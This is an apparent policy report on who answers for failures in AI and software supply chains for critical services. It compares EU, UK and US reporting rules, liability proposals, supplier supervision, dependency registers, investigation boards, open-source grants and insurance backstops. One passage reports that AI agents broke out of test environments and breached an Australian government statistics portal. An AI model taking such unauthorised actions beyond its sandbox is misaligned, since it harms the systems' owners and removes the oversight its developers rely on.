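| Water company that lost its supply | Reports at 24 hours, 72 hours and a month | Reports to its regulator within 72 hours | Reports to CISA within 72 hours if the federal rule is in force |
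| Who must repair | Utilities must manage their own risk; the vendor must repair its product from 11 December 2027 | Utilities must manage their own risk | Depends on the sector |
| Who can make the vendor pay without proving carelessness | Injured people, for products put on the market after 9 December 2026 | Injured people, but it is unclear whether software counts as a product | Injured people in many states, but courts disagree about software |

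### Duties that fall on nobody

Every reporting deadline in the table starts when an organisation becomes aware of the incident or decides that it qualifies. None of these laws sets a deadline for noticing an incident, so if the twenty utilities noticed nothing, no report would be overdue. Noticing can take days, as it did at the European Commission, which received its first alert five days after the theft of its cloud key.

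The law does not require anyone to repair the library. From December 2027, a vendor in the EU will have to share a fix if it writes one, but it could satisfy the law by removing the library from its own product. Other products would keep the bad version until their own makers acted.

Outside finance, these laws also don't require anyone to keep a register of which operators depend on which components. The EU's authorities might notice the connection between 63 reports about one library, particularly if the vendor's report names it. British and American authorities would have much less information. A hospital whose supplier uses the same library could first learn of the attack from a news site.

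Nobody has to confirm that the vendor, the integrator and all twenty utilities have cancelled their stolen credentials.

If the model were faulty and its developer withdrew it, none of the rules described here would require the developer to keep the old version running until the utilities had tested a replacement. DORA requires financial firms to plan how they would leave an important supplier, but a water company has no equivalent protection if its supplier ends the service.

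## Proposals for accountability from end to end

Legislators, researchers and think tanks have proposed ways to assign more of these duties to a named party. None was in force in early December 2026.

Plexal and GCSCC recommend defining who is accountable for security across the components of the AI supply chain, possibly with a role for insurance and regulation. They want every supplier to have regulatory, financial and reputational incentives to follow secure practices. They also recommend adapting existing cybersecurity standards to AI, training users and policymakers, and bringing scattered guidance together. They do not specify which party should be accountable for which component.

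*How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem*, a guest commentary by Melina Beykou for the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends setting rules according to the level of risk. Low-risk uses would have voluntary standards, while defence and critical services would have requirements that reach further up the supply chain.

### One company that answers for the whole system

When the triage program in the earlier example goes wrong, the hospital first has to work out whether the vendor, the integrator, the AI developer or the volunteers should fix it. Andrea Bertolini, an Italian legal scholar, proposed a simpler arrangement in a 2025 study for the European Parliament. For each high-risk AI system, one company would be strictly liable, meaning it would have to pay for harm even if it had not been careless. It could then try to recover the money from the supplier at fault.

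Bertolini's proposal covers compensation, but a law could make the same company responsible for repairs. For the triage program, that company would probably be the vendor, which would have to warn the hospital, obtain a corrected library or model, install it and confirm that the harm had stopped.

Aviation already works much like this. On 28 November 2025, Airbus announced that about 6,000 A320-family aircraft needed a repair because intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight-control computer. For most aircraft, the repair was to reinstall an earlier version of the software. European regulators ordered airlines to make the repair before the aircraft carried passengers again. Three days later, fewer than 100 aircraft still needed it. Another company made the computer, but Airbus was responsible for the whole aircraft and knew which airlines flew the affected version.

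A small AI vendor is in a much weaker position than Airbus, because it depends on a far larger company to repair the model it uses. It could refuse to buy from an AI developer that won't promise help with faults, notice of changes and continued access to old versions, but one small vendor has little bargaining power. A law that applied to every vendor supplying critical services would give them all more, because a developer that refused these terms would lose that whole market. Some small vendors might still stop supplying critical services, so it would make sense to apply the law first to the systems that could do the most harm.

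Customers can get some of this accountability without a new law. *More Parties, More Risks, More Opportunity*, from the American privacy think tank FPF, recommends contracts that include security obligations for models, notice of updates and a right to audit the supplier. That advice is more useful to a large bank than to a small hospital that has to accept a supplier's standard terms.

### Joint and strict liability

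Joint liability lets a victim claim the full loss from any of the liable companies, which protects the victim if one of them goes bankrupt before paying. In October 2020, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose a law that combined joint and strict liability for high-risk AI. The companies that controlled the system would have had to carry insurance, and they would not have been able to limit their liability to victims by contract. A company that paid more than its share could have recovered the excess from the others, according to how much control each had over the risk.

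Suppose the hospital loses £40,000 because of a fault in the base model, and the AI developer had 80% of the control over the risk. The hospital could collect the full £40,000 from the vendor, and the vendor could recover £32,000 from the developer. If the vendor were bankrupt, the hospital could claim the full amount from the developer.

Removing liability caps could also make a repair worthwhile for the vendor. In the earlier example, a £500,000 repair would have saved 50 hospitals £2 million, but contracts capped the compensation the vendor would owe at £250,000. Without the caps, the repair would cost the vendor less than compensation if at least 13 hospitals would otherwise claim. Strict liability makes claims easier to win and therefore more likely.

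In 2022, the Commission proposed a weaker approach, a directive that would have made carelessness easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. In Britain, the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee recommended in November 2025 that software companies be liable for security flaws in their products.

Many programmers worry that liability would drive away the volunteers who maintain free libraries. Liability had a similar effect in the 1980s, when lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine led most American manufacturers to stop making it. Congress responded in 1986 with a compensation fund that pays without proof of fault and gets its money from a tax on each dose.

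Volunteers would have even less reason to stay than the vaccine companies, since they earn nothing from their work. The usual answer is to exempt them and leave the liability with whoever sells the finished product, as the EU's new product liability rules do. The White House's 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy took the same position, but Congress did not make it law. An exemption removes the volunteers' main reason to fear liability, but someone still has to repair their code, and the vendor would have to do that work or pay for it.

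### Supervision of shared suppliers

Supervisors can look for weaknesses before anyone suffers a loss. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the British government to bring major AI and cloud providers under its scheme for companies critical to finance. The Treasury designated four cloud businesses in July, which fulfils only part of that request. If the scheme also covered AI developers, regulators could ask them how they test new versions, how long they keep old ones and which data centres they depend on. A scheme that covered every critical sector would let one team ask these questions on behalf of banks, hospitals and utilities.

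Inside Privacy's *European Commission Proposes Cybersecurity Act 2* describes the European Commission's proposed revision of the EU Cybersecurity Act (CSA2) as the first EU framework to address "non-technical" supply-chain risks, such as foreign interference, across the many sectors that NIS2 regulates. The Commission or at least three member states could start a joint risk assessment, according to Freshfields' *EU cybersecurity package*. The Commission would then identify "key ICT assets", which perform essential or sensitive functions. It would also designate high-risk suppliers from countries it considered a threat to EU security, as Clifford Chance's *EU cyber reforms proposed, including overhauled Cybersecurity Act* (2026) explains.

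Operators could not use a high-risk supplier's components in these key assets and would have to phase out any they already had. Mondaq's *European Commission announces new cybersecurity package* adds that they might have to arrange outside audits or buy from more than one supplier. Operators would pay the fines, which could reach 7% of worldwide turnover.

In early December, EU governments dropped the power to designate whole countries, reportedly because they feared Chinese retaliation. They kept the power to ban or remove individual companies' equipment (Kitson, 2026, *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security*). Replacing suppliers would be expensive. Xinhua's *EU cybersecurity revision could cost the Netherlands up to 2.2 bln euros* (2026) reports a study that estimated first-year losses for Dutch businesses at €290 million to €2.2 billion. A Dutch council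 for trade with China commissioned the study, Xinhua is Chinese state media, and the estimate predates the December change. However, the Dutch government had also raised concerns about the economic consequences.

CSA2 would do little about failures like the CrowdStrike update or the malicious LiteLLM releases, because both came from American companies that their customers had reason to trust. The audits and the requirement to use several suppliers would be more relevant to such cases than the bans.

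Supervision may also entrench large suppliers. Customers could treat designation as an endorsement, and a small competitor might not be able to afford the compliance staff. British regulators forbid designated companies to present their status that way. Regulators could supervise only suppliers that are already hard to replace, which would spare small competitors the cost. These measures would keep supervision from increasing concentration, but they wouldn't reduce the concentration that already exists.

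A supervisor with strong powers could itself cause a shared failure. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan US bill, would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to shut down or slow models it considers too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). After such an order, every triage program that uses the model could stop on the same day. The Pentagon took about seven months to replace Claude, so hospitals would need a manual fallback or an exemption while they found a substitute.

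### A duty to know and notify users

An AI developer that finds a fault in its model may not know that a hospital uses the model to sort patients. A duty to know and notify would require each supplier to keep a current list of its customers, pass on warnings and check that they had arrived. In the earlier example, 27% of warnings failed to pass through three organisations. If the developer could also write directly to the emergency ward, and those messages independently failed 10% of the time, only about 3% of warnings would fail by both routes.

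Bills before the US Congress concentrate instead on reports to the government. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) covers events such as the theft of model weights and the discovery that a model could help attack critical infrastructure. *Ross, Hurd, Beyer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen AI Security*, from Rep. Ross's office, describes a voluntary federal programme through which developers could disclose flaws in their models. Such a report would help the hospital only if an official passed the warning on.

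AI companies now largely decide for themselves how, when and what to report after their models break out of test environments (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*). In June 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into a statistics portal used by Services Australia, the country's social services agency. OpenAI learned of the breach in August. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company notified him only on 10 September, in a message to a general government inbox (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). A useful reporting duty would therefore specify whom to notify as well as a deadline. The breach prompted the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, which examines companies' reporting obligations, among other things.

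More notices could also make it harder to find the important ones. If each of a hospital's 200 software suppliers sent one notice a week, its staff would receive about 29 a day. The risk is familiar from prescribing software. A 2006 review of research by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. AI is also increasing the number of flaws that people find. In a May 2026 letter published by Rep. Latta's office, members of Congress asked the White House for a plan to coordinate high volumes of AI-generated reports. According to Legis1, one witness told a congressional hearing that software makers had fixed only 6% of 1,500 flaws disclosed through an Anthropic model.

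Sending fewer and better notices would answer this objection. If suppliers had to send urgent notices only when users needed to act, and one notice in 50 met that test, the hospital would get about four urgent notices a week. Software could compare the rest with the hospital's bills of materials. The EU is working on a related problem, the number of authorities to which an organisation must report the same incident. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) sets out governments' position on simpler cyber reporting rules, which are not yet law. These rules would make reporting less work for operators but would not reduce the number of notices they receive.

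### A national register of dependencies

If officials knew which critical services relied on which components, they could warn the right operators and spot widely shared components before they failed. The US took a step towards this in 2020, when the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, created by Congress, recommended that the government identify the most important infrastructure and give it special duties and support. In 2024, President Biden ordered a non-public list of "systemically important entities". A list of organisations doesn't show which models and libraries they share, so a full register would have to record those too.

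Recent bills would add only part of that information. Representative Suhas Subramanyam introduced the *Data Infrastructure Risk Reduction Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 7 May. It would give CISA 180 days to identify data centres that the government should treat as critical infrastructure, consider the security of their power and water supplies, and send Congress a strategy for defending them and nearby communities. The bill does not mention AI models, software or suppliers. Its main purpose is to protect people who live near data centres, as his office explains in *Rep. Subramanyam Introduces Bill to Protect Homes and Property Near Data Centers* (2026). The House referred the bill to a subcommittee on 8 May, which was still the latest action listed in FastDemocracy's *Data Infrastructure Risk Reduction Act* (2026) in July.

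Senator Mark Warner's Combat Emerging Threats to Critical Infrastructure Act, introduced in June, addresses the problem more directly. According to Tech Jack Solutions, it would require CISA to update its security plans for all 16 critical sectors within nine months and then every two years, and to assess weaknesses in AI model supply chains. The sector plans would still not list the components each operator uses.

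Medicines show how much a good register can help. A European medicine's licence names the manufacturer of its active ingredient. In July 2018, regulators learned that one Chinese factory's valsartan, a blood-pressure drug, contained a probable carcinogen. The register helped them quickly identify the affected products, although many companies sold them under different names. But the contamination had probably begun in 2012, when the factory changed its process, and the register did not help regulators discover it sooner.

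A register of AI components would also contain many errors at first. In 2024, EU financial supervisors ran a trial of the registers that financial firms now have to keep. Only 6.5% passed every data check, though most of the others had fairly few errors. Those registers list contracts, which a firm can find in its own files. Software libraries would be harder to list, because Bhuiyan and colleagues found that free tools miss many of them.

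Security specialists also object that a register would be a list of targets. An attacker who stole it could see which component would give access to the most hospitals. This concern is realistic because in early 2024 intruders broke into two CISA systems, one of which reportedly held information about how parts of American infrastructure depend on one another.

A complete official register would save attackers a lot of work, but they can already learn much of what it would contain from public contracts, job advertisements and stolen files, while defenders have no comparable overview. To limit the risk, each sector's regulator could keep its own part of the register and answer only specific queries, such as how many operators use a certain version of a library. A thief who broke into one regulator would then get only that part. Officials would need a secure way to combine the answers, because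 the register is meant to reveal dependencies that cross sectors.

### An independent investigation board

After a plane crash, investigators publish the causes so that other airlines can avoid them. The US tried something similar for computer security with the Cyber Safety Review Board, which President Biden created by executive order in 2021. Its members, from government and industry, completed three reviews, including the one in which they predicted a decade of exposure to the Log4j flaw.

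The board has been empty since January 2025, when the Trump administration dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese hacking of American telecommunications companies. SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board* reports that the memo dismissing them cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources".

The board also had weaknesses, as Hanson (2026) explains in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*. It could not compel anyone to testify, and it depended on officials to assign it cases. None of its reviews covered an accidental failure. Representative Andrew Garbarino, a Republican committee chairman, warned that it had no way to prevent conflicts of interest. His concern was reasonable because a Google executive was the board's deputy chair when it began reviewing Microsoft, although members could recuse themselves from a case.

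Two bills would create a successor. In September 2026, Senator Ed Markey proposed a five-member board. The president would appoint its members and the Senate would confirm them for five-year terms, with no more than three from one party. The board would not assign legal fault. Johnson reports that it could subpoena witnesses and would investigate hacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, as well as near misses and systemic weaknesses in the AI supply chain.

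On 17 November, Representatives Morgan Luttrell and Ritchie Torres introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would place a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA. The wider proposals include safeguards for the government's own AI agents and closer coordination between CISA and technology companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

The ROOT CAUSE Act followed several large failures that officials did not attribute to attackers. On 12 and 13 November, Microsoft's email service had problems worldwide when a fault from a July repair coincided with heavy traffic and reduced capacity. On 13 November, the Federal Aviation Administration halted departures at every US airport because of network trouble. Warner suspected that a rush to repair flaws found with AI had contributed to the month's outages. Hanson points out that each organisation explained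 its own failure, but no federal agency published an account that examined them together. An independent board could look for a common cause.

Investigations take a long time, however, and companies may say less if their answers could help someone sue them. Markey's bill partly addresses this by separating the board's work from decisions about fault. A similar rule bars the use of American air-accident investigators' reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Flying has become far safer since the US began investigating crashes systematically, but better engines, training and traffic control also contributed, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement came from the investigations.

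That system took decades to develop. In testimony for the Senate Homeland Security Committee's January 2024 hearing on the review board, Herr (2024) noted that the first US body to investigate air accidents dates from the 1920s, while the present one emerged only in the 1970s. A board established in law would be harder to close than one created by executive order. But even laws don't guarantee lasting reform. CSC 2.0 (2025), the project that continues the Solarium Commission's work, found that nearly a quarter of the recommendations the government had fully carried out had since lost that status.

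Both bills, like all others before this Congress, will lapse if they aren't passed before its term ends on 3 January 2027. The parties disagree about what should follow. House Democrats want new security rules for AI companies, while Republicans complain that the government isn't enforcing existing laws (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*).

### Public support for open-source projects

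Grants could pay for repairs that volunteers have no duty to make. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a bipartisan discussion draft from June, would require CISA to award grants to US-based developers of critical open-source packages. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the money would pay for repairs, security evaluations and regular maintenance. AI companies would also have to give these developers access to advanced models that can find and fix flaws.

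OpenSSL, a free library that encrypts much of the world's web traffic, offers some evidence that money helps. It received about $2,000 a year in donations before researchers found the serious Heartbleed flaw in 2014. Technology companies then paid for full-time developers. In 2020, James Walden found that the project's code quality, level of activity and working practices had improved dramatically. The money came from companies rather than a government, and Heartbleed may also have attracted volunteers.

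Taxpayers might object to subsidising software that large companies profit from. A levy on companies that sell products containing the library would be fairer but hard to collect. Officials could also pick the wrong projects, because a library may attract little attention until it fails. The requirement that developers be based in the US would exclude many maintainers of code that American hospitals depend on. Money also can't prevent every mistake. LiteLLM has a company and paid staff behind it, and they still forgot to cancel an exposed key.

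The proposed access to AI models has a similar limit. Volunteers could find more flaws without having more time to repair them, unless the models also wrote reliable fixes.

### Insurance with a government backstop

Strict liability does little for a hospital if the liable company can't pay. In two papers in 2024, Cristian Trout proposed compulsory insurance for developers of the most powerful models, with the government as insurer of last resort. The precedent is nuclear power. Owners of large American reactors must carry $500 million of insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every owner contributes to a shared pool, which brings the total coverage to about $16 billion.

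A government backstop would limit insurers' losses when many claims arrive at once. In the earlier example, an insurer covers 50 operators for £1 million each, and a shared failure strikes all of them once in 500 years. If the insurer paid the first £10 million and the government paid 80% of the rest, the insurer would lose £18 million in such a year instead of £50 million. It would need to hold far less capital and could probably charge lower premiums. The government would pay £32 million in that year, an average of £64,000 a year over the 500 years.

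Operators and insurers might become careless if they expected the government to pay, so the insurer in this example keeps part of every loss. The government could also charge a fee and require basic precautions, such as a tested manual fallback. The right fee depends on β, which nobody knows. If β were 0.3 instead of 0.1, the government's average cost would triple.

Experience with similar schemes is limited. Since 2002, the US has promised to share insurers' losses from major terrorist attacks, but it has never had to pay. Without a scheme, governments have to improvise after a disaster. When a cyberattack stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in 2025, the British government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to protect the company's suppliers.

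### How the proposals compare

Each proposal would mainly help with one or two of the seven steps of remediation.

| Proposal | Step it would help most | Who would pay first | Evidence from a similar system |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answerable company | Installing the fix and verifying it | The vendor | Aviation: airlines repaired nearly all of about 6,000 Airbus aircraft in three days |
| Joint and strict liability | Producing a fix | The vendor and the AI developer | Vaccines: lawsuits drove manufacturers away before Congress created a fund |
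| Supervision of shared suppliers | Noticing the fault | Large suppliers, and operators that have to replace a banned one | Finance: the schemes are too new to judge |
| Duty to know and notify | Telling those affected | Suppliers, and operators that have to read the notices | Medicine: doctors overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts |
| National register | Finding the component | Operators that supply the data | Medicines: regulators traced valsartan quickly but noticed the fault years late |
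| Investigation board | Noticing similar faults in future | Taxpayers | Aviation: flying became safer, for several reasons |
| Support for open-source projects | Producing a fix | Taxpayers | Software: OpenSSL improved after companies funded it |
| Insurance with a backstop | Verifying, if the policy pays for specialists | Operators and suppliers, through premiums | Nuclear power: the pool has never faced a very large loss |

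Some of the proposals depend on others. A duty to notify works better if a register shows whom to warn, and a vendor can more safely accept liability for a whole system if it can buy insurance. Grants for open-source projects would be the easiest to introduce alone, because they don't require agreement about who is at fault.

The proposals help least with cancelling stolen credentials, because only the account holders can do it. A law could require the vendor to collect a signed confirmation from each account holder, but it couldn't ensure that the holder had found every credential.
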